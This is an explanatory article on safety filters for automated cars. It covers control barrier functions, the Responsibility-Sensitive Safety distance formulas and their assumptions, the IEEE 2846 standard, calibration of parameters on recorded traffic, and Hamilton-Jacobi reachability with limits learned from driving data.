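# Learned safety filters for automated driving: how they relax rule-based assumptions, and why their guarantees stop at the training distribution

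## What a safety filter does in an automated car

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a car without a human at the controls. Usually, perception software turns camera, radar and lidar signals into an estimate of where the car is and what surrounds it, a planner proposes the car's next action, and low-level controllers carry it out. Many planners now contain neural networks trained on recorded or simulated driving, with no proof that these networks will avoid a collision. A safety filter is a separate component between the planner and the vehicle. It passes the proposed action if it meets a safety test, and otherwise changes or replaces it.

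Engineers can write a safety filter's test by hand, from physics and fixed assumptions about other road users, or they can build a learned filter, which estimates parts of the test from data. Both kinds have the same parts, which are easiest to see in a hand-designed filter.

### The loop from sensors to vehicle

At every control step, ten or twenty times a second in the simulations below, the filter receives the current state and the planner's proposed action. In a simple car model, the state x consists of position, heading, speed and steering angle. A filter that guards against collisions with other vehicles also needs their states, and one that guards against leaving the road needs the road edges from a map or perception. The action u is typically an acceleration and a steering rate. The filter returns one action of the same kind, the vehicle executes it, and the sensors measure the result.

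*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial on the main designs by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, assumes that the filter has direct access to the true state. On a real road, the filter has only an estimate of that state. If perception misses a pedestrian, the filter computes its answer as if the pedestrian were not there.

The filter does not need to know where the car is going. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) treat this as the design's main advantage, because one team can build a planner for speed and comfort while another builds the filter, and the planner can change without a new safety proof.

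### Why "no collision yet" is not enough

A dangerous action rarely causes a crash immediately. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering angle doesn't match the curve of the road for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road afterwards, but it may no longer be able to stay on it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, has no room to swerve, and can brake at 6 m/s² at most. It needs 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 m, to stop. If the lorry is 30 m away, the car has not yet collided, but it will hit the lorry whatever the planner proposes. The safe set excludes this state because it contains only states from which the car can still avoid a collision at all future times, under the filter's assumptions.

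The condition has to cover all future times because a journey outlasts any planning horizon. A filter that guaranteed only five collision-free seconds could let the car reach a state from which it can avoid a collision for five seconds but no longer. No program can check infinitely many future steps, so designers look for a controlled invariant set, in which every state has some available action that leads to another state in the set. If the set also contains no collision states, the car can stay in it and avoid collisions indefinitely, and the filter only needs to check that the next step keeps the car in the set.

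It is easy to find a safe set but hard to find one large enough to drive in. Cars standing still in an otherwise motionless scene form a safe set, but a car that never moves is useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype vehicles that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the largest safe set by solving a game between the vehicle and a worst-case opponent. The standard numerical method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, which is one reason researchers train neural networks to approximate the answer.

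### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Hsu and colleagues divide every filter into a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback. The monitor tests for safety, either by evaluating a function that scores states or actions or by simulating the car's next few seconds. The intervention scheme determines what the filter returns when the test fails. The fallback is a simple manoeuvre the car can always resort to, such as braking in lane.

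The monitor allows a proposed action only if the fallback would still keep the car safe afterwards. The fallback works at the start, and every allowed action leaves it working at the next step, so the guarantee follows by induction. A car may finish its journey without ever using the fallback, because the filter only has to keep it available.

### Switching to the fallback

The simplest intervention is to replace the planner's action entirely. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) analyses a long-standing design of this kind, the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a black box, drives as often as possible, and a simpler baseline controller provides the fallback. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when a safety condition is about to fail, and switches back once the condition holds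 with a margin. The condition can come, for instance, from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and required responses that Mobileye researchers proposed in 2017. The safety proof covers the baseline controller, the vehicle and the switching condition, and does not depend on how the advanced controller works internally.

Designers can stack these arrangements. In a pull-over manoeuvre that Eberhart and colleagues work through, the first fallback stops the car at a chosen place, on the assumption that other vehicles hold their speed. If another vehicle speeds up or slows down, a second fallback takes over and only avoids collisions, without trying to reach the chosen place.

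Switching has a drawback in practice: if the planner keeps moving the car towards the edge of the safe set, control flips back and forth between planner and fallback. Wabersich and colleagues show this on an inverted pendulum, a standard test problem in which a motor must keep a rod upright. Near the edge of the safe set, the switching filter's commands jumped rapidly between those of the two controllers.

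### Finding the closest permitted action

The alternative is to correct the proposal as little as possible. At each step the filter solves

min ‖u − u_planner‖², over all actions u that the vehicle can execute and that satisfy a safety constraint.

If the planner's action already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that does, which may be a slight turn of the wheel when a switching filter would brake hard.

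The constraint often comes from a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and zero at its edge, so that h works as a safety margin. To count as a CBF, it must leave the car at least one executable action u, at every safe state, for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under the action u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as the margin gets smaller, and at the edge, where h = 0, it may not shrink at all.

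For the car and the lorry, let d be the distance between them, v the car's speed, a its acceleration and b its maximum braking. A suitable margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/(2b). Its rate of change is −v − va/b, and the inequality rearranges to

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With b = 6 m/s², γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the acceleration limit is +8 m/s² when the lorry is 80 m away. An ordinary car can't accelerate that hard, so the filter passes any proposal. At 50 m the limit is −1 m/s², so if the planner proposes to hold its speed, the filter returns gentle braking at 1 m/s² instead. If the car were still doing 20 m/s at 40 m, the filter would require braking at 4 m/s², and at about 33 m it would require the full 6 m/s². Full braking always satisfies the inequality inside this safe set, so the filter always has a permitted action.

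When the action enters the vehicle model linearly, the constraint is linear in u and the problem becomes a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve within milliseconds. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

### A hand-designed filter in simulation

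In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) built such a filter to keep a car on the road. They covered the car's outline with three circles and used each circle's distance to the left and right road edges as the margin h, which gave six constraints. Their planner was a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), which they deliberately left undertrained so that it often ran off the road.

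The filter was tested on four maps: a laboratory track with an eight-lane intersection, a German highway interchange, an urban intersection, and an artificial intersection with winding lanes. Each map had five runs with different random seeds, each lasting 30 seconds, or 600 control steps. Without the filter, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions with the road edges on the four maps, and with it there were none. The filter's computation took less than 25 milliseconds per step.

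The before-and-after contrast is stark, but the test was narrow. It covered ten minutes of filtered driving by a 16 cm model car with no other vehicles present. The car could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s², several times what a road car can do. These generous limits matter because the filter needs at least one action that the car can execute and that satisfies all the filter's constraints. Xu and colleagues warn that an abrupt lane narrowing can leave no such action, especially under tight limits. The optimisation then has no solution, and the guarantee no longer holds.

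*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, measured how much this matters in traffic. It simulated 12 to 16 full-size cars on a real intersection and a real roundabout, with braking limited to 6 m/s². Under ten unsafe policies, the cars collided 1.39 times per kilometre without a filter. Five CBF filters with a horizon of only one step lowered the rate to between 0.25 and 1.22, and every remaining collision followed a step at which the optimisation had no solution. The lorry example shows why. If h is just the distance d, with no allowance for stopping, the constraint lets a fast car keep its speed while d is large. By the time the constraint requires braking, the car may already need more distance to stop than it has left.

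All six filters that checked a braking fallback through to standstill avoided every collision, but they interfered to different degrees. One that switched between the planner's action and full braking used the fallback 65.7 times per 1,000 vehicle-steps. Xu and colleagues' new filter, which looks for the closest permitted action and keeps the same fallback in reserve, used it 3.3 times. These results assume that every car cooperates and broadcasts its state and route without delay, conditions that don't exist on any present-day road.

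### Two ways to be wrong

A safety filter makes an unnecessary intervention when it rejects an action that would have been harmless. Fallback-based filters are prone to this by design. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, attribute it to the monitor checking whether the fallback would succeed rather than whether the planner's own course would. Suppose the planner is steering around a parked van with plenty of room, and the fallback is to brake in lane. Halfway through, braking would no longer stop the car short of the van, so the filter rejects the manoeuvre even though it would have cleared the van. Such interventions make the trip slower and less comfortable, and a needless hard stop can surprise the driver behind.

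A false-safe error is the opposite mistake, in which the filter accepts an unsafe state or action as safe. Suppose the road in the lorry example is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², but the filter still assumes 6. At 20 m/s the real stopping distance is 50 m. With the lorry 45 m away, the filter computes a margin of nearly 12 m and commands moderate braking, when even full braking would no longer avoid the crash. The filter's mathematics is sound, but its braking figure is wrong. False-safe errors matter most for the safety case, and tuning a filter to intervene less often risks causing more of them.

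### Operating conditions and training data

One response to the wet road is to keep the car off it. An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, for example "divided motorways, up to 110 km/h, in dry weather". Hsu and colleagues interpret every safety guarantee as a statement of this kind, which names the conditions under which the system will not fail in a specified way.

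A learned component adds a second boundary, its training distribution, which nobody writes down the way they write down the ODD. This is the probability distribution over scenes from which the training data came. If a company collects its data on Californian motorways by day, lane changes in sunshine are common in that distribution and a lorry shedding its load is very rare. A car can still encounter a shed load within its ODD, while driving at a legal speed on a dry divided motorway, and its learned components would have almost no information about that scene.

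Distribution shift is a difference between the scenes a system encounters in use and those in its training or calibration data. Moving a policy from a roundabout to an intersection is a simple example. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 simulations, the safest group of policies, driving without a filter, collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map used for training and 0.59 times per kilometre on the other map, about twelve times as often.

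The hand-designed filter in the same study prevented all collisions on both maps because its proof relies on braking limits and road geometry, not training data. By contrast, according to Hsu and colleagues, a learned filter's neural network safety test carries no guarantee by itself, and the probabilistic guarantees that statistical theory can add hold under the assumption that training and deployment scenes come from the same distribution.

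## The RSS safe distance and the assumptions behind it

A car on a motorway with others ahead, behind and on both sides can't stop one of them from swerving into it, so no driving rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS with a more modest aim, that a car should never cause a crash and should compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

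RSS takes its standard from tort law, where the duty of care requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It interprets this duty as five rules. A car must keep its distance from the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where it can't see, and must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. Formulas make the rules precise using speeds, distances and a few fixed parameters, which set what the car may assume about other road users.

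### Deriving the following distance

Take two cars in one lane, both moving forwards. The rear car carries the safety filter and travels at speed v_r, and the front car travels at v_f. If the front car suddenly brakes, the gap the rear car needs depends on four parameters:

- ρ, the response time between the moment the front car starts braking and the moment the rear car does;
- a, the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time;
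- b_ego, the braking rate that the rear car is sure to reach afterwards;
- b_lead, the hardest braking expected of the front car.

In the worst case, the rear car is still accelerating during the response time. It covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and ends up at speed v_r + ρa. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the rear car covers a further (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_ego). The front car covers v_f²/(2b_lead) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

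d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_ego) − v_f²/(2b_lead)).

Taking the maximum with zero sets the safe distance to zero when the front car is so fast that the difference is negative. For a stationary obstacle and an instant response, the formula reduces to v_r²/(2b_ego), which gives the 33 m stopping distance in the earlier lorry example.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 3 m/s², b_ego = 6 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 31.5 m during the response time and reaches 33 m/s. It then needs 33²/12 = 90.75 m to stop, while the front car needs 30²/16 = 56.25 m. The safe distance is 31.5 + 90.75 − 56.25 = 66 m. The two-second rule taught to human drivers gives 60 m.

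This calculation compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it is valid only if they don't collide before then. They don't if b_ego is smaller than b_lead, because once the front car is the slower one, it stays slower until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, works through the possible cases and calls this inequality between the braking rates crucial.

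Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the RSS formula can fail when the rear vehicle has the better brakes. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² is following a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s², both at 30 m/s. When the lorry brakes, the car holds its speed for a one-second response time and then brakes too. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the car's stopping distance is shorter than the lorry's. But the car closes 2 m on the lorry before it starts braking and another 2 m before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry if the initial gap is less than 4 m. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula also calculates how much the gap shrinks before the speeds match, and uses the larger of the two required distances.

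### The lateral distance and the proper response

Cars also drift sideways, so RSS defines a safe lateral distance. Let v₁ and v₂ be the lateral speeds of the left and right car, counted as positive towards the right. Both cars may accelerate towards each other at a_lat during the response time, which changes their lateral speeds to v₁′ = v₁ + ρa_lat and v₂′ = v₂ − ρa_lat. They then brake sideways at b_lat until they no longer drift. With a margin μ for ordinary wobble, the safe lateral distance is

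d_lat = μ + max(0, (v₁ + v₁′)ρ/2 + v₁′²/(2b_lat) − [(v₂ + v₂′)ρ/2 − v₂′²/(2b_lat)]).

The terms before the square bracket add up to the left car's movement to the right, and the bracket contains the right car's movement in the same direction. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, suggests a_lat = 0.2 m/s², b_lat = 0.8 m/s² and a response time of 2 s for human drivers. With these values, a car that was going straight can drift 0.4 m during the response time and another 0.1 m while it corrects. The total of 0.5 m equals the space on each side of a 2 m wide car centred in a 3 m lane.

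A situation is dangerous only when both the longitudinal and lateral distances are too short. The proper response, which is the RSS term for the required fallback manoeuvre, depends on which distance became too short last. Two cars driving side by side have no longitudinal gap, so the danger begins when one drifts too close to the other, and both must then stop drifting. A car that closes in on another in the same lane may accelerate at up to a during the response time, but must then brake at b_ego or harder until it has regained the safe distance or stopped. A stationary car may not set off while the situation remains dangerous.

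The front car, in turn, must brake no harder than b_lead. If another driver breaks these rules, the car must swerve or brake to avoid a collision, provided this doesn't violate its duties to anyone else.

### What the theorem promises

Under the RSS theorem, no two cars collide if all lanes of the road share the same geometry and every car on it complies with the proper response at all times.

A one-sided version of the guarantee covers following in a single lane. A car that always responds properly will never hit the car in front, as long as the car in front doesn't brake harder than b_lead or reverse. The following car's guarantee therefore depends on another driver staying within these limits.

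The proof treats each pair of cars separately and uses induction over time. When one of the cars first sets off, the situation is not dangerous, and the two can't collide without first being in a dangerous situation. If the situation never becomes dangerous, there is no collision. If it does, the gap at the first dangerous moment has just shrunk to the safe distance, which by definition is enough for the proper response to succeed against the worst permitted behaviour of the other car. The cars therefore reach either a safe gap or a standstill that lasts until the gap is safe, without colliding. The same argument then applies from that point.

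In traffic with more than two cars, the RSS definitions must not give a car contradictory duties. The proper response to each neighbouring car sets an upper limit on acceleration, so a car can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this would no longer hold if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind. If the car ahead was slowing down at the same time, the car in the middle would have to accelerate and brake at once.

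The induction also works when braking builds up gradually. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) modelled braking this way for cars with human drivers and recomputed the safe distance to match. *Slow Down Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the longitudinal rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion.

Eberhart and colleagues point out that engineers must derive a separate RSS rule for each driving scenario, and Hasuo expects a comprehensive set of rules to take enormous effort. RSS does not protect the vehicle in scenarios that have no rule.

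### The assumptions one by one

An assumption is too strict if it makes the filter prepare for worse conditions than the car meets, which causes unnecessary interventions and long gaps. If an assumption is too lax, the filter makes false-safe errors.

**Bounded braking and acceleration.** The rear car has no way of knowing how hard the front car can brake, so the filter uses an assumed maximum, b_lead. If b_lead were infinite, the filter would have to allow for every car ahead stopping instantly, and the safe distance in the example would grow from 66 m to 122 m. If b_lead is too low, the proof no longer applies. For example, if b_lead is 8 m/s² but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², a rear car that starts 66 m behind could hit it at about 12 m/s (42 km/h) in the worst case. Intel's suggested limit is also 8 m/s², a driving-school rule of thumb in Germany, although according to the same document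 modern cars can reach 12 m/s².

The acceleration term also increases the required distance. For city driving at 50 km/h with a two-second response time, Intel found that raising a from zero to about 4 m/s² doubled the distance from 40 to about 80 m. German drivers customarily leave 25 m at that speed.

**Fixed response time.** In the 66 m example, increasing the response time to 2 s would raise the safe distance to 118 m, and reducing it to 0.5 s would lower the distance to 42 m. A filter that assumes 0.5 s in a car that needs 1 s therefore permits gaps that are 24 m too short.

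The true response time can change during a journey. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies cars that send their planning to a remote computer over a wireless link, which makes the response slower and less regular. The filter first checks the gap against the safe distance for the longer remote response time. If the gap is too short, the filter checks it again using the time needed to switch to the on-board planner and respond from there. A gap that passes only the second test counts as "guarded", and the car gets its own planner ready to take over. If the gap fails both tests, the car switches to its own planner and carries out the proper response.

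**Correct perception.** The formulas use measured positions and speeds as if they were exact. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 2 m/s in the example, the computed safe distance shrinks by almost 8 m. A filter can guard against missed vehicles by treating every doubtful detection as real, but it will then brake for vehicles that aren't there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject the assumption that a speeding car is hidden in every place the sensors can't see, because nobody could drive normally under it. In *Vision Zero* they accept that perception errors and failed brakes would still cause crashes. They estimate that such failures would occur in fewer than one in 100 dangerous situations, but say that a rate of one in 100 would be far too high for an automated car.

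**Separable longitudinal and lateral motion.** RSS maps curved lanes onto straight ones and then treats motion along the lane and across it as independent. They aren't independent, because cornering and braking draw on the same tyre grip. A car whose tyres can provide 7 m/s² in total, and which uses 4 m/s² of that to hold a bend, has √(7² − 4²), or about 5.7 m/s², left for braking. This is less than the 6 m/s² in the example, so the assumption is too lax on sharp bends.

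In other cases the separation is too strict. The basic rule for following another car allows only for braking, even if the next lane is empty. Hasuo cites an extension that also permits swerving, which allows a much shorter gap. Car parks have no lanes to straighten, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give separate definitions for them, based on the arcs along which vehicles can travel.

**Fixed right-of-way rules.** At a junction, RSS gives one route priority, and a car on that route may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering. Without this assumption, a car on a main road would have to slow down for every vehicle waiting at a stop sign. But drivers do run stop signs, so RSS requires a car with a green light to brake for one stuck in the junction if it has enough distance.

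When the distance is too short, the rules determine only who is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car hits the pedestrian without breaking any RSS rule. This does not violate the no-collision theorem, which assumes that everyone complies with the rules. A filter meant to prevent such a collision would have to account for people who ignore the lights, so it would slow the car at many crossings where nobody steps out.

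**Known road friction.** Both braking parameters depend on the road surface. If rain halves them in the example, to 3 and 4 m/s², the safe distance grows from 66 to about 100 m. A filter always set for rain would keep the 100 m gap on dry roads, where a third of it is unnecessary, and one set for dry roads would let the car follow much too closely in the rain. The mismatch is much larger on ice.

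### Can fixed parameters cope with real roads?

Koopman and colleagues calculated how much the safe distance varies for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. They divided each car's possible braking rates into bands. With good brakes and ordinary grip on both cars, the safe distance was about 40 m. It fell to 1.4 m for a follower with exceptional grip behind a leader with very poor brakes, and rose to 727 m for a follower on ice behind a leader with exceptional grip. No single setting can cover that range, because a setting safe enough for ice would require gaps of several hundred metres on a summer day, which other road users wouldn't tolerate.

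Many conditions besides ice change how hard a car can brake. Brakes lose force when they overheat or get wet, worn tyres grip less, and a car slows less quickly downhill. Upgraded tyres or brakes can let the front car brake harder than its assumed limit. Road surfaces can also differ between two cars on the same stretch of road. In snow, the front car can brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

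The original RSS paper already addresses part of this criticism. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values, with separate ones for wet, icy and snowy roads and for human and robotic drivers. Koopman and colleagues go further in the same paper that sets out the criticism. Intel funded that paper and employed its third author, Jack Weast. They divide the operational design domain into many small regions, each with its own bounds, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph. The RSS proof then applies within each region, for that region's worst case. The car chooses a region using maps, weather reports and its own measurements, and switches to one with more cautious bounds when needed, for instance before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

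This keeps the proof valid, but the filter still has to identify the road conditions correctly. If it mistakes black ice for a wet road, it applies a valid theorem with the wrong numbers. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but they defend it because it separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate. For the same reason, they keep probability distributions out of the RSS equations, since they think including them could lose much of the benefit of a formal proof.

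### How IEEE 2846 treats the assumptions

Regulators have not settled on universal values, but a standard from the engineering association IEEE, IEEE 2846-2022, now sets out the minimum kinds of assumption that safety models for automated driving must make about other road users. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) explain in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* that, for each scenario, the designer identifies which movements could bring another road user closer to the car and sets a bound on each. When the car follows another vehicle and has nothing behind it, the only relevant bound is the leader's maximum braking. For a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the designer must set bounds on speed, acceleration and braking in both directions, and on how fast the pedestrian can turn.

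The bounds have to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which means behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. This definition excludes a front car stopped instantly by a falling boulder, but it doesn't specify how rare an emergency stop must be before a designer may ignore it.

IEEE 2846 is also narrower than RSS. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard doesn't prescribe how the automated car itself should behave or how to check conformity, and doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another. The RSS theorem needs both the limits on other road users and the proper response. IEEE 2846 covers only the limits, so a company can satisfy it without having a no-collision proof. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the standard also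 addresses what other road users may do but not what they may expect of the automated car.

### Calibrating the parameters on recorded traffic

If foreseeable behaviour has a measurable rate, traffic recordings should help to set the bounds on it. Certad and colleagues tried this with almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The video contains 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each scenario, a program found the matching encounters and took the largest observed value as the bound. The hardest braking was 2.0 m/s² over 328 encounters with a vehicle ahead, and 2.5 m/s² over 132 encounters with a cyclist ahead.

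Setting b_lead to 2.0 m/s² would be dangerous. At 50 km/h, with the other parameters as in the 66 m example, Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula would give a safe distance of less than 6 m, compared with 27 m when b_lead is 8 m/s². The 2.0 m/s² figure reflects only encounters in which no lead vehicle braked hard, but b_lead has to cover emergency stops.

The lateral figures err in the other direction. Vehicles passing alongside reached lateral accelerations of up to 1.2 m/s², six times Intel's suggested limit, but a momentary peak in a recording is a poor estimate of what a driver will sustain. A filter that applied this peak over a two-second response time would predict a sideways drift of 2.4 m and treat nearly every passing car as a danger.

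Other researchers looked for dangerous moments in larger collections of everyday driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calibrated RSS on 200 cut-ins recorded in Shanghai, all with a time to collision below three seconds. Time to collision is how long two cars would take to collide if they kept their present speeds. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) instead tuned the parameters by optimisation and evaluated the result on driving data from Los Angeles. This method was designed to need little collision data.

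The calibrated and suggested values differ considerably. Hasuo quotes ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b_ego = 4 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s² from a 2020 calibration study by Xu, Wang and Wu. For two cars at 30 m/s, these values give a safe distance of 70 m. Intel suggests the same braking rates but a response time of 1 s and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s², which give 116 m.

The largest of these tests, in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), used 6,146 car-following episodes from Shanghai motorways, of which 223 were near-crashes. The researchers added RSS to two automatic speed controllers and compared them with the human drivers. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe. But the original formula was too conservative, so they replaced the maximum acceleration a with the car's actual acceleration one time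 step earlier, counting braking as zero, and added a gap for standstill. The modified controllers drove faster on average and left smaller gaps. In most of the near-crashes, the shortest time to collision still rose, on average from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other.

In the 66 m example, the same change would cut the safe distance to 49 m for a car holding its speed, before adding the standstill gap. Intel considered a similar reduction for its library but rejected it because the filter would have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as the car gathering speed downhill, and because, if the formula became a regulation, the car would have to keep the full distance regardless of its planned motion. The near-crash results don't remove the first objection, because the original term was included to cover sudden acceleration during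 the response time.

Even a well-calibrated RSS parameter has the same value for every driver, cautious or reckless. Researchers have therefore reformulated RSS as a reachability problem with limits learned from data, or adjusted its parameters while the car is driving.

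## Learning the limits of other drivers' behaviour

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability takes the limits on other drivers' actions as an input. It models an encounter as a game in which the car tries to keep its distance and another driver tries to cause a collision. An engineer chooses which actions each player may use, and allowing the other driver a wider range of actions makes the filter more cautious.

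### The game and its equation

Let x be the joint state of the two cars, meaning their positions, headings and speeds. The car chooses an action u_A from a set U_A, the other driver chooses u_B from a set U_B, and f(x, u_A, u_B) is the resulting rate of change of x. A function ℓ(x) measures the distance between the two car bodies and is negative when they overlap. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, write the game as

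∂V/∂t + min{0, max_{u_A ∈ U_A} min_{u_B ∈ U_B} ∇V · f(x, u_A, u_B)} = 0, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x).

The unknown V is the value function. Time runs backwards from 0 to −T, and V(x, −T) is the smallest distance that will occur in the next T seconds if both players choose their best actions throughout. If it is negative, the other driver can force a collision within that time. Each part of the equation has a plain meaning:

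- V(x, 0) = ℓ(x) is the starting point. With no time left to play, the smallest distance is the present one.
- ∇V · f is the rate at which the safety margin changes under a given pair of actions. The gradient ∇V contains the sensitivity of the margin to each part of the state, and f contains the speed at which each part changes.
- max min is the contest. The car picks the action that is best for the margin, and the other driver, who moves second and knows the car's choice, picks the reply that is worst for it.
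- min{0, …} stops the value from rising as the computer looks further ahead. Two cars that come within a metre of each other and then separate have still come within a metre.

The solution supplies the safe set and the permitted actions that a filter needs. The safe set consists of the states where V is not negative. At the edge of this set, the filter permits only actions that keep V from falling whatever the other driver does. V can also serve as the margin h in the CBF inequality, as it does in *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The value function in that paper, for two cars and a horizon of one second, covered a grid of 41 million states and took about three hours to compute. The car then only has to look up values while driving.

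### Existing safety models as special cases

Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues show that several well-known safety models are versions of this game, although most of their designers didn't have HJ reachability in mind. The versions differ in the actions each player may use and in whether the car tries to avoid the collision.

| Model | Actions open to the car | Actions open to the other driver | Type of game |
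|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Everything the vehicle can do | Everything the vehicle can do | The car avoids, the other driver attacks (max min) |
| Forward reachable sets | Everything the vehicle can do | Everything the vehicle can do | Both steer towards a collision (min min) |
| Safety Force Field (NVIDIA) | Procedures that end in a stop | Procedures that end in a stop | Both pick the most dangerous procedure (min min) |
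| RSS | One fixed braking manoeuvre | One fixed braking manoeuvre | No choice left |
| Constant velocity | Present speed and steering | Present speed and steering | No choice left |

The RSS row leaves out the response time, although a set of actions that changes over time could represent it. The row also needs two calculations, one along the lane and one across it.

The choice of assumption can greatly change the gap a filter requires. For example, two cars follow one another at the same motorway speed. The follower can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², the leader can brake at 8 m/s², and the filter looks two seconds ahead with no response time. Under constant velocity, any gap is safe because neither car gains on the other. In the worst-case game, both cars brake fully and the gap shrinks by ½ × (8 − 6) × 2² = 4 m, so the cars need at least that much. With forward reachable sets,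 the follower might accelerate while the leader brakes, so the required gap is ½ × (3 + 8) × 2² = 22 m.

RSS braking gives 4 m here, the same as the worst case, because a leader in the same lane can do nothing worse than brake. The two models differ when the other car is in the next lane. The worst-case model allows that car to swerve into the automated car at any moment, while RSS assumes it brakes and goes straight. A filter that accounts for the swerve would classify ordinary driving alongside another car as unsafe.

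Limits between these extremes would be more useful. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues tried limits that depend on speed. In their example, each car kept only 20% of its steering range at the top speed and only 20% of its acceleration range at the lowest speed. This noticeably changed the unsafe set. They chose these limits by hand, but proposed learning from data how the limits depend on the state.

### Fitting a limit to safe driving

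*Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning these limits from recordings of safe interactions. The method assumes that reasonable drivers never enter a state from which they couldn't avoid a collision. If so, the recorded drivers stayed inside a controlled invariant set, and their actions provide some information about its shape. The method looks for a set of allowed actions for each state that contains the actions drivers took and few others.

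A control barrier function describes such a set, but the ordinary kind doesn't work here. Leung and colleagues drew an ellipse around the car, with half-axes of 5.4 m and 2.4 m, and used a function b of the relative position that is zero on the ellipse and positive outside it. Pressing the brake doesn't change a position immediately. It changes the speed, which then changes the position, so the action appears only in the second derivative of b. A high-order CBF handles this by applying the barrier idea twice. It first defines

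ψ = db/dt + α₁(b)

and then requires

dψ/dt + α₂(ψ) ≥ 0.

The increasing functions α₁ and α₂ control how quickly a driver may approach the ellipse. For the highway results, Leung and colleagues chose straight lines, α₁(b) = p₁b and α₂(ψ) = p₂ψ, which turns the requirement into

d²b/dt² + (p₁ + p₂) db/dt + p₁p₂b ≥ 0.

The learned description of reasonable driving therefore consists of two slopes. Their effect is easiest to see when b is simply the distance d to an obstacle. For a driver approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, the inequality limits acceleration to at most p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, slopes of 1 per second mean that a reasonable driver is already braking at 5 m/s² or more. With slopes of 2 per second, the limit is +20 m/s², which is too high to restrict any driver.

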